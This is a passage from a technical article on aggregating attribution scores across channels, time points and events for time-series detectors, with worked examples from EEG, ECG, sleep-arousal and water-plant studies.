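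Longer recordings also inflate absolute sums. Completeness fixes the signed total at any length, and random errors in the attributions partly cancel in a signed sum but accumulate in an absolute one. A one-minute recording at 256 values a second has 15,360 attributions per channel. If an irrelevant channel's attributions are independent random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.0001, its signed sum is typically about 0.01 in size, since the error grows with the square root of the length. Its absolute sum is about 1.2, more than the largest possible change in a probability, so a noisy method can push an irrelevant channel to the top of an absolute ranking.

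Restricting the sum to a short window around the onset reduces this noise, but it breaks completeness unless the attributions outside the window are zero. Reporting the sum of the excluded attributions shows how much of the score the window leaves out.

Padding adds time points that are not part of the recording. A six-hour overnight recording at 256 values a second fills about 66% of a table with $2^{23}$ columns, and padding fills the rest. If both the padding and the baseline are zero, the padded cells get no attribution and leave the sums unchanged. If the baseline is random noise, the zeros in the padding differ from it and can receive attributions. The analyst can exclude these cells from the channel scores, but should then check how much of the total attribution they contain. Dividing by the padded length also makes the mean score per time point too small.

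Whether to average or sum a channel's entries depends on what an entry represents. With a complete attribution method, each entry is a share of the score, so the entries should be added. Suppose a network has separate inputs for an EEG channel at 256 values a second and an oxygen sensor at one value a second. Over one minute, the EEG entries add up to 0.4 and the oxygen entries to 0.1. The mean per entry is 64 times larger for oxygen, although EEG contributed four times as much to the score.

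A mean is more suitable than a sum when each entry is an intensity, such as a gradient or a mask weight between 0 and 1. Taking the mean of absolute values instead of their sum also helps when comparing windows of different lengths, because a longer window contains more entries. A mean can also correct the error that arises when software computes one Shapley value for a whole segment of a channel and copies it to every time point in the segment, because summing the copies multiplies the value by the segment's length.

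*An Empirical Evaluation* corrects this by dividing each segment's value by the segment's length. Suppose one channel has a ten-point segment worth 0.3 and another has a 50-point segment worth 0.1. Copying each value to every point in its segment and summing gives 3 and 5, so the less important channel ranks first. Dividing by length restores the correct order. In the paper's tests of eight ways to segment a series, this correction improved the attributions in the vast majority of cases. Equal-length segments usually did as well as more elaborate segmentations. They also avoid the reversal, because summing the copies multiplies every value by the same number.

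Attributions depend less on a signal's physical unit than gradients do. Chen, Chen and Ye (2024) show in *Why Groups Matter* that integrated gradients and Shapley values leave an input's attribution unchanged if its unit changes and the model changes to match. In a linear model, a channel with weight 2 and a deviation of 1 from the baseline contributes as much as one with weight 1 and a deviation of 2, and both methods give each channel an attribution of 2. The gradients of the two channels are 2 and 1, so the squared-gradient score of Horel and colleagues ranks the first channel higher. Their simulated test avoided this problem because all inputs had the same variance.

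### Time points or whole channels as players

With Shapley values, the analyst can treat each channel as one player instead of summing over time points. The channel's score can then differ from the sum of its time-point values.

Suppose the output is 1 only if two time points of channel A and one time point of channel B are all present, and 0 otherwise. If the three time points are added one at a time, only the last one added changes the output, and each is last in a third of the possible orders. Each time point therefore gets 1/3, and summing over time points gives 2/3 to A and 1/3 to B. If whole channels are added instead, each is last in half of the orders, so A and B get 1/2 each.

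Flores, Molina and Tejada (2014), in *The Shapley Group Value*, study the general case in which all $n$ players are needed. If $c$ of them merge into one player, the merged player gets

$$\frac{1}{n-c+1}$$

With $n = 3$ and $c = 2$ this is 1/2. If the output required 256 time points of A and one of B, summing over time points would give A a score of 256/257, while treating each channel as a single player would still give each 1/2. So summed Shapley values can favour a channel because the model samples it at a higher rate.

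Merging the time points of only one channel creates a new distortion. If the output requires four time points from each of two channels, A and B, each channel gets 1/2 whether we sum the values of its time points or treat the whole channel as one player. If we merge only A's points, there are five players, so A gets 1/5 and B's four points together get 4/5. A fair comparison between channels therefore requires treating every channel as one player.

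#### Why pairwise interactions cause no difference

The two calculations agree whenever interactions involve at most two time points. To see why, measure the payoff $v(S)$ relative to the baseline and split it into dividends. The dividend $d(R)$ is the part of the output that appears only when all the inputs in the set $R$ are present:

$$v(S) = \sum_{R \subseteq S} d(R)$$

Every payoff has such a decomposition, because games that pay only when a given set is complete form a basis for all games, as Flores and colleagues note. An input's Shapley value is the sum of its equal shares of these dividends, a standard result that *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025) restates:

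$$\phi_i = \sum_{R \ni i} \frac{d(R)}{|R|}$$

If a dividend requires $r$ time points spread over $m$ channels, and $k$ of those points are in channel A, summing over time gives A the fraction $k/r$ of the dividend. If each player is instead a whole channel, the dividend requires all $m$ channels to be present, so A gets $1/m$ of it.

- For a single time point in A, both fractions are 1.
- For a pair inside A, the fractions are $2/2$ and $1/1$, so A gets the whole dividend either way.
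- For a pair with one point in A and one in B, both fractions are $1/2$.
- For two points in A and one in B, the fractions are $2/3$ and $1/2$, as in the example above.

The two channel scores are therefore equal if the dividends of all sets of three or more time points are zero. They can also be equal when larger interactions exist, for instance when each such interaction involves two time points from each of two channels.

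Deep networks can combine many time points at once, so agreement is unlikely in general. Integrated gradients behaves like summed Shapley values here. If the output is the product of the three inputs in the example, each input gets 1/3, and the channel sums are again 2/3 and 1/3.

#### What groupShapley adds

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, apply the Shapley formula directly to groups of inputs. They prove that a group's value equals the sum of its inputs' individual Shapley values if the model is a sum of one function per group and the groups are statistically independent. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as the pairwise case shows. Grouping also makes exact calculation feasible. With 50 inputs in five groups, the number of terms in the formula falls from $2^{49}$ to $2^4$.

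Simulations with ten normally distributed inputs, divided into three or five groups, measured the average difference between grouped and summed values. With independent inputs, a linear model with added products of two inputs from different groups showed no real gap, as the dividend argument predicts. The gap grew with the correlation between the inputs, even for a linear model without products. This happens because absent inputs are filled in based on the known inputs, so the payoff can contain interactions among three or more inputs that the model lacks.

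One result from Jullum and colleagues does not fit this argument. Even with independent inputs, they report a large gap between the two scores for a model that links pairs of inputs from different groups through terms of the form $ab + ab^2 + a^2b$. Each term involves only two inputs, so the exact scores should agree. They estimated each expectation from 1,000 random samples, which adds some error, but a model with the same kind of terms inside groups showed no comparable gap. The cause is therefore unclear, and the result is weak evidence that nonlinear pairwise terms make the two scores differ.

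#### Changing how a channel is encoded

Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer summed values. Chen and colleagues give a practical argument for the same view, using credit risk models. They describe a borrower's late payments by two counts, those under three months late and those over three months late. A lender could instead record the total number of late payments and the number over three months late, which contains the same information.

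In their example, all of the borrower's late payments are more than three months late, and either these payments or a third input is enough to bring the predicted risk close to 1. With the first encoding, the late payments get a summed Shapley value of about 1/2. The second encoding describes them with two non-zero numbers, each sufficient by itself, and the summed Shapley value rises to about 2/3. The grouped value is the same for both encodings. A similar problem could arise with a sensor that transmits running totals instead of separate readings.

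The sum of integrated gradients also stays the same under this change, because the change is linear. Nonlinear changes can alter it. When Chen and colleagues replaced one input with its ratio to another, the score for the group of inputs fell from 0.58 to 0.49.

Summing can also make a channel's score fall when its evidence becomes stronger. In another example from the same paper, two inputs in one group raise the output and a third input outside the group lowers it. Increasing one of the group's inputs from 2 to 4 reduced the group's summed Shapley value from 1.33 to 1.16 and its summed integrated gradients from 2.00 to 1.50. The third input now lowered the output less, so its negative attribution shrank. Because the output was already close to 1 and could barely rise, by completeness the group's total had to fall too. The grouped Shapley value stayed at about 1.

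Treating each channel as a single player loses the time course. The Owen value, which *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) describes for general games, restores it in two steps. It first computes a Shapley value for each group, here a channel, and then divides that value among the group's members, here the time points. In the three-point example, each point of A gets 1/4 and the point of B gets 1/2. The resulting map has an entry for every time point, and each row sums to its channel's score.

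### ShaTS on a water-treatment plant

The usual practice in industry has been to sum attributions over time. Franco de la Peña and colleagues list several earlier systems that compute SHAP values for every time point and add them up by sensor. Their own method, ShaTS, instead groups the values by sensor or time step first, and can also treat all the sensors in one stage of a plant as a single player.

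They tested it on recordings from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant built for security research. The data include cyberattacks with physical effects, such as false sensor readings and switched pumps. The input to a recurrent network was a ten-second window with 69 values per second from 44 sensors and actuators. There are more values than devices because each valve or pump has a separate 0-or-1 input for each of its states. Grouping by device also recombines these inputs.

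The network detected 21 of the 28 attacks in the test data. For each detected attack, Franco de la Peña and colleagues converted every device's score to a fraction of the window's total, then averaged these fractions over the attack. They compared the top-ranked device with the one under attack, and did the same for the plant's six stages.

| | ShaTS | Summed Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked device ranked first | 14 of 21 attacks | 6 of 21 attacks |
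| Attacked stage ranked first | 19 of 21 attacks | 8 of 21 attacks |

In one attack on a single sensor, ShaTS gave that sensor 91.7% of the total attribution. Kernel SHAP, summed over time points, gave the attacked sensor 17.8%, slightly less than another sensor's 17.9%.

This gap may not come from grouping alone, because the two methods also differed in how precisely they estimated their values. ShaTS used 880 subsets for each of its 44 values. Kernel SHAP estimated 690 values, one for each input at each time step, from 3,428 subsets in total. Random error in those estimates could spread the attribution over many sensors even if exact values, summed over time, would have identified the right one. Comparing the methods on a model small enough for exact calculation would separate the effect of grouping from that of estimation error.

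The test also checks whether the top-ranked device is the attacked one, which is not always the device the network relied on. In one attack on a valve, ShaTS ranked a different valve in the same stage first. The explanation could be wrong, or the network may have detected the attack through its effects on other equipment. Either way, an operator using the ranking to find the source would look at the wrong valve, though in the right stage.

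The savings in computation are clearer. ShaTS computes 44 device values however long the window is, so its running time stayed nearly constant as Franco de la Peña and colleagues increased the window from two to 60 steps. Kernel SHAP soon took more than one second per window, too slow for a plant that produces a new measurement every second. With many subsets and reference examples, it also needed more than the graphics card's 16 gigabytes of memory. However, a ShaTS score for a whole sensor does not show when its values mattered. To find that out, an operator needs a second calculation with time steps as the groups.

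### GroupSegment-SHAP

Kim and Park (2026), in *GroupSegment-SHAP*, keep some of the time course by using blocks as players. Each block covers a group of related channels over one stretch of time. The method has four steps:

1. It measures the statistical dependence between every pair of channels in the training data, including nonlinear dependence, and clusters the channels into groups.
2. For each group, it cuts the recording wherever the distribution of the values changes significantly.
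3. It treats every combination of a channel group and one of its time segments as a player.
4. It estimates the players' Shapley values by adding them in random orders, with each absent value replaced by its channel's mean.

This leaves few players. For ten-second heart recordings with 12 leads, the number falls from 12,000 separate values to about 32 blocks on average.

Kim and Park compared GroupSegment-SHAP with five other methods on phone motion data, the load on a power transformer, heart recordings and stock prices. They masked the values with the highest attributions first and measured how much the prediction error rose. Masking the values ranked highest by GroupSegment-SHAP raised the error most on all four datasets. Its lead over the next-best method ranged from about 9% on the transformer data to about 60% on stock prices. Kim and Park did not include ShaTS because it needs groups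 chosen in advance.

They also built artificial data in which they knew which blocks determined the answer. The overlap between the true and the highlighted values was 0.40 for their method and 0.32 for the next-best method. They note that this test may favour their method because the true patterns had the same block structure as its players.

How the channels were grouped mattered more than having fewer players. On all four datasets, random groups did worse than no grouping, even though they left as few players as the dependence-based groups. Segmentation made a smaller difference. On the transformer data, the full method scored 25.9, and replacing the detected segments with fixed ones lowered the score to 23.3. Without channel groups, detected segments did worse than fixed ones (18.2 against 20.8), so finding change points helped only when combined with grouping.

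The running time varies with the data because the method must search each new recording for change points. On the transformer data, it ran 3.4 times as fast on average as TimeSHAP, which uses time steps as players. On the heart recordings, it took 2.4 seconds per example, about ten times as long as WindowSHAP, which uses fixed windows.

Grouping channels is a limitation when ranking them individually. To compare methods, Kim and Park divide each block's value evenly among its cells, so all channels in a group get identical rows. In the heart recordings, the neighbouring chest leads V4 and V5 form one group, so all seven rules for combining a row would rank them equally, even if the network used only one of them.

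## Pooling events to score channels for a dataset

Explaining many events produces a table of channel scores, with a row for each event and a column for each channel. Averaging each column gives a global ranking of the channels. The analyst has to decide which events to include and how much to weight each one. Either decision can reverse the ranking, even with the same model and attribution method.

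### Which events to include

| Event pool | What the average describes | What it leaves unseen |
|---|---|---|
| True detections | Why the detector responds to real events | Errors, and evidence that keeps the score low |
| All detections | Why the detector raises alarms, right or wrong | Missed events and quiet periods |
| False alarms | What triggers the detector by mistake | What it relies on when it is right |
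| Missed events | Why the score stayed low during real events | What makes a detection succeed |
| Quiet periods | Why the score stays low when nothing happens | What raises it during an event |

Researchers often pool only true detections. *Beyond Local Inspection* (Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks that detect four heart conditions in electrocardiograms (ECGs), to study what the networks learned rather than how they fail. *EEG-Xplain* (Ma and Wang, 2026), a framework for explaining large pre-trained EEG networks, also requires a predicted probability of at least 0.7. *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (Wagner, Mehari and colleagues, 2023) keeps the 100 strongest predictions for each diagnosis, which show the model's patterns most clearly. Strict filters give cleaner averages, but these may not describe borderline alarms.

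Engelmann, Storkey and Bernabeu (2021), in *Global explainability in aligned image modalities*, give a further reason for leaving out other cases. They found that explanations for retinal images were very noisy when the model was not confident, and they consider it unsound to map the evidence for a disease that the model does not predict. This objection applies to their attribution method, Grad-CAM, because it keeps only positive evidence. Signed attributions are still meaningful when the score is low, because the negative entries show what lowered it.

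Pooling only true detections requires expert labels, but a hospital can pool all detections from its own unlabelled recordings. Both pools depend on the detection threshold. Across Kraft and colleagues' five training runs, the largest pool of true detections would have been almost twice the size of the smallest, even though the recordings and labels were the same.

#### What keeps a detector silent

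A detector may rely heavily on a channel whose main effect is to prevent alarms. Take a sleep detector with the logit

$$z = -3 + 5e - 5m$$

where $e$ is 1 if the EEG changes and $m$ is 1 if the sleeper moves. An EEG change without movement gives a logit of 2, a probability of about 0.88. An EEG change with movement gives a logit of −3, a probability of about 0.05, so the detector stays silent. Every detection therefore has $m = 0$. If the baseline has no movement either, the movement channel gets an attribution of zero in every detection and ranks last. In the moments when both signals change, it gets −5 and the EEG gets +5.

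A different baseline can reveal part of this effect. If half of the baseline examples contain movement, the movement channel scores +2.5 in every detection because movement is absent. But the pool still contains no examples in which movement prevents a detection.

Bender, Beinecke and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification*, found this kind of counter-evidence by including normal recordings. They applied integrated gradients to a network trained on more than two million ECGs, using 200 recordings each of atrial fibrillation, left bundle branch block and normal heartbeats. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular rhythm in which the P wave, a small bump before the main spike of each heartbeat, is missing. In the normal recordings, P waves received strongly negative attributions for atrial fibrillation. These were larger in magnitude than the positive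 attributions in recordings with the condition, so pooling only detections would have missed some of the strongest attributions.

The T wave, which follows the main spike, gave a similar result for left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction. Cardiologists look for a T wave that points the opposite way from the spike. This sign received only small positive attributions in recordings with the condition, while normal T waves in healthy recordings received large negative ones.

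Bender and colleagues found attributions concentrated on artefacts, such as noise or a drifting signal, in several recordings where the network missed atrial fibrillation. They saw the same in a recording that the network classified correctly, with a probability of about 0.90. A pool of true detections can therefore include correct classifications based on irrelevant signals, and averaging may hide them.

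Quiet periods have no predicted onset, so the analyst must choose which time points to explain. Random time points show the detector's ordinary behaviour, while those with the highest scores below the threshold are more likely to show evidence for an onset that was counteracted. If the baseline is also quiet, completeness makes the attributions at either kind of time point sum to a small number. Either all the attributions are small, or large positive and negative ones mostly cancel. Attributing the logit makes this cancellation easier to see than attributing a probability close to zero.

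### Averages with and without signs

Let $s_{e,c}$ be the score of channel $c$ in event $e$, and $N$ the number of events. Two common ways to combine the scores differ in when they discard the signs:

$$\text{absolute value of the mean} = \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{e=1}^{N} s_{e,c}\right|$$

$$\text{mean of absolute values} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{e=1}^{N} \left|s_{e,c}\right|$$

*Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* uses both the absolute value of the mean and the mean of absolute values. The first gives less weight to channels that raise the output in some examples and lower it in others. The second identifies the channels with the largest average effect, whatever its direction. A third option, the signed mean, keeps the direction of the average effect, so a channel with a mean of −6 might rank last by the signed mean but first by its absolute value.

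In the following example, three events have channel scores in hundredths of a probability. The scaled version divides each event's absolute scores by their sum before averaging, so each event's scaled scores sum to 1.

| | EEG | Pulse | Breathing | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event 1 | 4 | 9 | 0 | |
| Event 2 | 4 | −9 | 0 | |
| Event 3 | 4 | 3 | 15 | |
| Signed mean | 4 | 1 | 5 | breathing, EEG, pulse |
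| Mean absolute score | 4 | 7 | 5 | pulse, breathing, EEG |
| Mean scaled score | 0.266 | 0.507 | 0.227 | pulse, EEG, breathing |

Breathing leads the first ranking although it has no role in two of the three events. The pulse has the largest effect in both of those events but comes last because its 9 and −9 cancel. Taking absolute values moves the pulse to first place. Scaling then puts the EEG ahead of breathing because event 3 no longer counts for more than the others.

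The choice of events to pool also affects the ranking here. The signed scores of the three events sum to 13, −5 and 22. If the baseline score is 0.15 and the threshold is 0.20, events 1 and 3 are detections with scores of 0.28 and 0.37, while event 2 is a missed event with a score of 0.10. Without event 2, the signed and absolute means are both 4 for EEG, 6 for pulse and 7.5 for breathing. Pulse then ranks second by either mean, but with all three events it ranked last by one and first by the other.

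#### Cancellation and noise

*AtP* (2024), a paper on finding which components of a language model affect its behaviour, measures cancellation with a ratio that also works for channels:

$$1 - \frac{\left|\sum_e s_{e,c}\right|}{\sum_e |s_{e,c}|}$$

The ratio is 0 if all of a channel's effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. In the example, it is 0 for EEG and breathing and about 0.86 for pulse. *AtP* averages absolute effects because effects often cancelled in its data, which could have hidden important components.

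But taking absolute values prevents random errors from cancelling across events, just as it does across time points. If an irrelevant channel's scores are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, its mean absolute score is about 0.04 however many events are pooled, while the absolute value of its mean score falls to about 0.0004 for 10,000 events. A channel that scores 0.03 on every event would therefore rank below the irrelevant channel by mean absolute score, but far above it by the absolute value of the mean.

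*Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations* (2022) also warns that positive and negative values can cancel in a signed average, and considers variance as an alternative because it singles out fewer inputs than the mean absolute value. Across events, though, variance measures how much a channel's contribution changes. The EEG scores 4 in every event of the example, so its variance is zero and it would rank last.

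#### The effect of scaling

Scaling makes sense if every event should count equally, whatever its score. *CFIRE* (2025), a method that turns many local explanations into a set of rules for each class, scales each explanation by the sum of its absolute values before selecting the important inputs. But scaling also magnifies weak explanations. A quiet period with channel scores of 0.001 and 0.002 counts as much as an alarm with scores of 0.2 and 0.4, even if the small scores are mostly numerical error.

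Dividing by the signed total instead is riskier. Event 2 has a total of −5, so this division would turn the pulse's −9 into +1.8 and the EEG's 4 into −0.8, reversing both signs. A total near zero could also make the scores arbitrarily large.

### Weighting by event, patient and class

Even a plain average gives more influence to events with larger attributions. In the three-event example, breathing has 15 of the 48 points of absolute attribution, or 31%, but its average share across the three events is 23%. The EEG has 25% by the first calculation and 27% by the second, so averaging the shares moves it ahead of breathing.

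Gumpfer and colleagues use the first kind of calculation to measure how much positive attribution falls in the part of the heartbeat that clinical guidelines identify as relevant. Before pooling, they scale each map to the same range, from 0 to 1. A map with many moderate values still has a larger total than a map with one sharp peak, so it counts for more in the pooled result.

Engelmann and colleagues weight each map by the model's predicted probability, which reduces the influence of uncertain predictions. With a complete attribution method, confident predictions already carry more weight because their attributions sum to a larger difference between the model's output and its baseline output. Weighting by probability as well would count confidence twice.

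#### Patients with many events

If one patient has 200 arousals and nine others have 20 each, the first patient supplies 53% of the events. An average over events mostly describes that patient. Averaging within each patient first gives everyone the same weight:

$$\bar{s}_c = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\frac{1}{n_p}\sum_{e \in p} s_{e,c}$$

Here $P$ is the number of patients and $n_p$ is the number of events from patient $p$. The average over events is better for learning what drives a typical alarm, and the average over patients is better for learning how the detector works for a typical patient. The average over patients is less stable if some patients have only one or two events.

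Researchers can also balance the pool when they build it. Gumpfer and colleagues take exactly two heartbeats from each recording, so a fast heart does not count more than a slow one. Their data come from PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 ECGs from 18,869 patients, according to Wagner and colleagues. Because some patients have more than one recording, weighting recordings equally weights patients roughly but not exactly equally.

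#### Common and rare classes

Unequal class sizes cause a similar imbalance. Engelmann and colleagues had 3,261 retinal images with diabetic retinopathy, 2,440 with glaucoma and 933 with retinal detachment. In a pool with these proportions, retinal detachment would get 14% of the weight in the average. Engelmann and colleagues instead compute one average map per disease and then take the unweighted mean of the three, so each disease gets a third of the weight.

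An average that weights classes equally can still hide a class that behaves differently. Gumpfer and colleagues score 13 attribution methods by how far they exceed chance in finding the relevant part of the heartbeat, where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. DeepSHAP, a relative of DeepLIFT, averaged 44% over four heart conditions and ranked sixth. In its worst condition, reduced blood supply to the heart muscle, it scored −38%, the second-lowest worst-condition score among the methods. The researchers therefore rank the methods by their worst condition, since a clinic would apply the same method to every patient.

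### Aligning events in time

Events do not need to be aligned in time to rank channels, because each channel's attributions are summed over time. Alignment matters when the analyst wants an average map that shows when each channel contributes. With signed sums, averaging the maps before summing each row gives the same channel scores as summing first. The order does matter with absolute sums. For example, if a channel's rows in two events are (5, −5) and (−5, 5), taking absolute sums first gives an average score of 10, but averaging the rows first gives (0, 0) and a score of 0.

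Engelmann and colleagues consider images aligned when each pixel position shows the same relative position on the object. They mirror images of right eyes to match left eyes, and the average of 1,714 retinal images still shows landmarks such as the optic disc. An analyst can check recordings similarly by averaging the signals around the predicted onset. If a recognisable waveform remains, the time points correspond. Oscillations can cancel in the average even when they occur at the same time, so averaging the signal's power is safer for an EEG.

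Ma and Wang average attributions across recordings at each time position only for event-based tasks, such as detecting bursts of epileptic activity. They don't do this for networks that distinguish depressed from healthy people using resting EEG, where the tenth second of one recording has no relation to the tenth second of another.

Detected events can be aligned at their predicted onsets, though these can be several seconds away from the change in brain activity. If each event has a half-second burst of attribution at a random time within a ten-second range, averaging the maps lowers the burst to about a twentieth of its height but doesn't change the channel's total score. A low, broad hump in the average map may therefore come from brief bursts at slightly different times.

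#### Heartbeats as a common clock

The main spike of each heartbeat is a more precise reference point. Wagner and colleagues cut out the attributions from 300 milliseconds before its peak to 500 milliseconds after it. This window keeps real durations, but at 120 beats a minute it already reaches the next spike. Alternatively, they train a second network to label the parts of each heartbeat and then average the attributions for each part, whatever its length.

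Gumpfer and colleagues instead stretch or compress every beat to 500 steps. A 100-millisecond spike then takes up 50 steps at 60 beats a minute and 100 steps at 120, so the spikes no longer match in width. Stretching a beat from 250 values to 500 by interpolation also roughly doubles the sum of its attributions. Computing channel scores before resampling avoids this change.

Getnet and colleagues use wider time bins because physical activity makes the parts of a heartbeat hard to locate. Their network uses three ECG leads to recognise activities such as walking and running, with data from 54 people. They divide the interval between one spike and the next into four equal bins, then pool the attributions in each bin across correctly classified segments. The two middle bins, which roughly contain the T and P waves, almost always scored higher than the outer two, which contain the spikes.

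#### Shifting the baseline

The resting ECG that Getnet and colleagues use as a baseline must also line up in time with the recording. Where a spike in one falls opposite a flat stretch in the other, the difference $x - x'$ is large. If the recording were a delayed copy of the baseline, the times of both spikes could receive attributions even though the heartbeat had not changed. Those attributions could cancel in the total, so checking completeness would not reveal the problem.

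Their remedy is to try every shift of the baseline within one heartbeat and keep the one that best matches the recording:

$$d^* = \arg\max_{0 \le d < P}\left|\sum_k x_k\, x'_{(k+d) \bmod P}\right|$$

Here $P$ is the length of one baseline heartbeat in time points. One shift is enough only if the two heart rates are similar. If the heart beats 60 times a minute at rest and 120 times during a run, every other spike in the running segment has no counterpart in the baseline.

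The alignment also tends to lower the attributions at the spikes. The tall spikes dominate the sum in the formula, so the best shift tends to align the input's spikes with the baseline's, which makes $x - x'$ small there. Getnet and colleagues explain the spikes' low attributions by saying that exercise changes the spikes little, but the method would tend to produce low attributions there anyway. Bender and colleagues used a zero baseline and found the largest attributions at the spikes. The two networks perform different tasks, so the baseline may not explain the whole difference.

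### What to show beside the average

#### Spread and uncertainty

A channel can average 5 by contributing 5 to every event, or by contributing 15 to a third of them and nothing to the rest. The median and quartiles distinguish these cases. In the three-event example, the medians are 4 for EEG, 3 for pulse and 0 for breathing, the only ranking that puts the EEG first. The standard deviations are 0, 7.5 and 7.1, so the EEG is also the only channel whose average equals its contribution to every event.

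Bender and colleagues plotted the distribution of each ECG lead's scores separately for patients and healthy people. For atrial fibrillation, every lead's median score was close to zero in both groups, but its scores were significantly higher in patients. Lead V1, on the right side of the chest, showed the largest difference. Cardiologists often look in this lead for the small, fast waves that replace the P wave.

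A ranking should also come with a measure of how much it would change with other data. The bootstrap estimates this by drawing many new pools from the original at random, with replacement, and repeating the calculation on each. Events from the same person resemble one another, so the bootstrap should draw patients rather than single events. Gumpfer and colleagues draw whole recordings, which keeps the two heartbeats from each recording together. Two of their attribution methods scored 22.9% and 22.8%, with intervals of 21.6% to 24.2% and 20.5% to 25.0%, respectively. Two channels whose intervals overlapped this much would effectively be tied.

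Attributions can be systematically wrong even when the interval is narrow. To detect reduced blood supply to the heart muscle, cardiologists following guidelines examine the ST segment, a low stretch between the main spike and the T wave. On the same network and recordings, one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer, gave this segment 4.6% of the positive attribution, while a variant that uses only the sign of each input value gave it 63.8%. More recordings would make both figures more precise but would not remove the difference between them. Gumpfer and colleagues compared the maps only with guidelines, so the result does not show which figure better describes the network.

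#### How often a channel comes first

Counting the events in which each channel ranks first prevents a few extreme events from dominating. In the example, each of the three channels ranks first once by signed score. By absolute score, the pulse ranks first twice and breathing once. The EEG never ranks first by absolute score but ranks second in every event, so it helps to also report how often each channel ranks in the top two or three.

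#### Separate rankings for each class

Ma and Wang rank channels separately for healthy and depressed people, using integrated gradients on 100 examples from each group. In the healthy group, the channels O1, O2 and T6, towards the back of the head, were among the strongest positive contributors to the prediction "healthy". In the depressed group, the same three channels were the strongest negative contributors to the prediction "depressed".

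These results may describe the same effect in both groups, even though they look like a contrast. The probabilities of depression and health sum to 1, so lowering one raises the other, and the three channels pushed the prediction towards "healthy" in both groups. To find out whether a channel helps separate the groups, the analyst has to explain the same output in both and compare the scores.

Kim, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *CAFO*, define a measure that makes this comparison. If $\bar{s}_{k,c}$ is the average score of channel $c$ in class $k$ and there are $K$ classes, the channel's relative importance for class $k$ is

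$$R_{k,c} = \bar{s}_{k,c} - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne k}\bar{s}_{j,c}$$

Each channel's relative importance values sum to zero over the classes. A channel with averages of 5, 5 and 5 in three classes has an overall average of 5 but a relative importance of zero in each class. A channel with averages of 6, 0 and 0 has an overall average of 2, but its relative importance is 6 for the first class and −3 for the other two. The overall ranking would put the first channel above the second, even though only the second distinguishes a class.

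CAFO's network learns a weight between 0 and 1 for every channel during training, and these weights serve as the scores, so CAFO is not a post-hoc method. The same formula also works with post-hoc attributions averaged over time. Kim, Hahn and colleagues tested both approaches on recordings from a glove with two sensors per finger, where they knew which sensors mattered for each of ten movements. They used the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect result, to measure how well each method identified those sensors. Across four network designs, CAFO scored between 0.53 and 0.72 and integrated gradients between 0.58 and 0.86, with each method doing better on two of the designs.

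#### Clusters of events

Events in one class share a label, but the model may respond to them in different ways. Wagner and colleagues looked for subgroups within classes by clustering attribution maps without subgroup labels. The subgroups were clearer in the maps than in the ECG signals or the network's internal features. In an exploratory analysis, Wagner and colleagues used the maps to find clinically meaningful subtypes of one kind of heart attack.

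An analyst can also cluster events by their channel scores, but the choice of scores affects the clusters. In the three-event example, events 1 and 2 have identical scaled absolute scores and would form one cluster, with event 3 in another. If the analyst keeps the signs, events 1 and 2 also separate, because their pulse scores have opposite signs. Before giving a cluster a clinical meaning, the analyst should check whether its events come mainly from one patient or one recording device.

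## A sleep-arousal detector explained both ways

In October 2025, Kraft and colleagues published a study of a sleep-arousal detector that gives its users both local and global explanations. Eight professional scorers used it, so the study also provides evidence on whether such explanations help. The top channels differ between the published local and global rankings, and several of the choices described above could account for the difference.

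### The task and the detector

Scorers mark where each arousal begins in a night's recording. The number of arousals per hour helps doctors diagnose disorders such as obstructive sleep apnoea, in which the upper airway repeatedly narrows or closes. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine defines an arousal as an abrupt change in EEG frequency that lasts at least three seconds and follows at least ten seconds of sleep. Breathing and limb movements help scorers identify the cause, but the arousal itself must be visible in the EEG.

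*Comprehensive Polysomnography (CPS) Dataset* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2024) describes the data, which are 113 overnight recordings from a hospital in Esslingen, Germany. Experts labelled the arousals, starting from the suggestions of commercial software. The labels distinguish causes such as breathing problems and leg movements, and record whether the cause came before the visible change in the EEG. The detector treats all the labelled arousals as one class.

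The detector is the U-Net introduced earlier, but five layers deep instead of the original eleven. It takes about 40 input channels. Seventeen are raw signals, including a single EEG lead. The others, which software derives from the recording, include blood pressure estimates, sleep stages and four summaries of EEG frequency.

In their earlier paper, Kraft and colleagues trained versions of the detector with different sets of channels and tested them on 14 other patients. Precision is the share of detections that match a labelled arousal, and recall is the share of labelled arousals the detector finds.

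| Channels | Precision | Recall | F2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most channels | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| One EEG lead, one eye channel, chin muscle | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| One EEG lead | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| No EEG, eye or chin-muscle channels | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The scorers in the user study worked with the first version. The last row matters for interpreting that version's channel ranking because a detector without any EEG still found 70% of the arousals. Nearly 80% of the patients had obstructive sleep apnoea, so many of their arousals probably accompanied a breathing problem that other sensors picked up.

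### Ten channels for one arousal

Kraft and colleagues chose DeepLIFT for the local explanation partly because it is fast and uses little memory, which matters for an input of more than 300 million numbers. The 60-second display around each predicted onset shows the ten channels with the highest totals over all time points, highest first.

Dots along each signal mark the time points with positive attributions above a threshold, and darker green means a larger attribution. Users can choose among three thresholds, which give a brief, medium or detailed explanation. Six of the eight scorers preferred the medium level, and two preferred the detailed one.

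The display leaves out all evidence against an arousal, so a doubtful detection can look well supported. The detector flags an event whenever its score reaches 0.11, a low threshold chosen to avoid missing arousals. Suppose the baseline score is zero, the positive attributions sum to 0.60 and the negative ones to −0.45. The score is then 0.15, just enough for a detection, but the scorer sees dots only for the 0.60. The system also offers a separate curve of the detector's score over time, which would show that the score is low.

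#### The noise baseline

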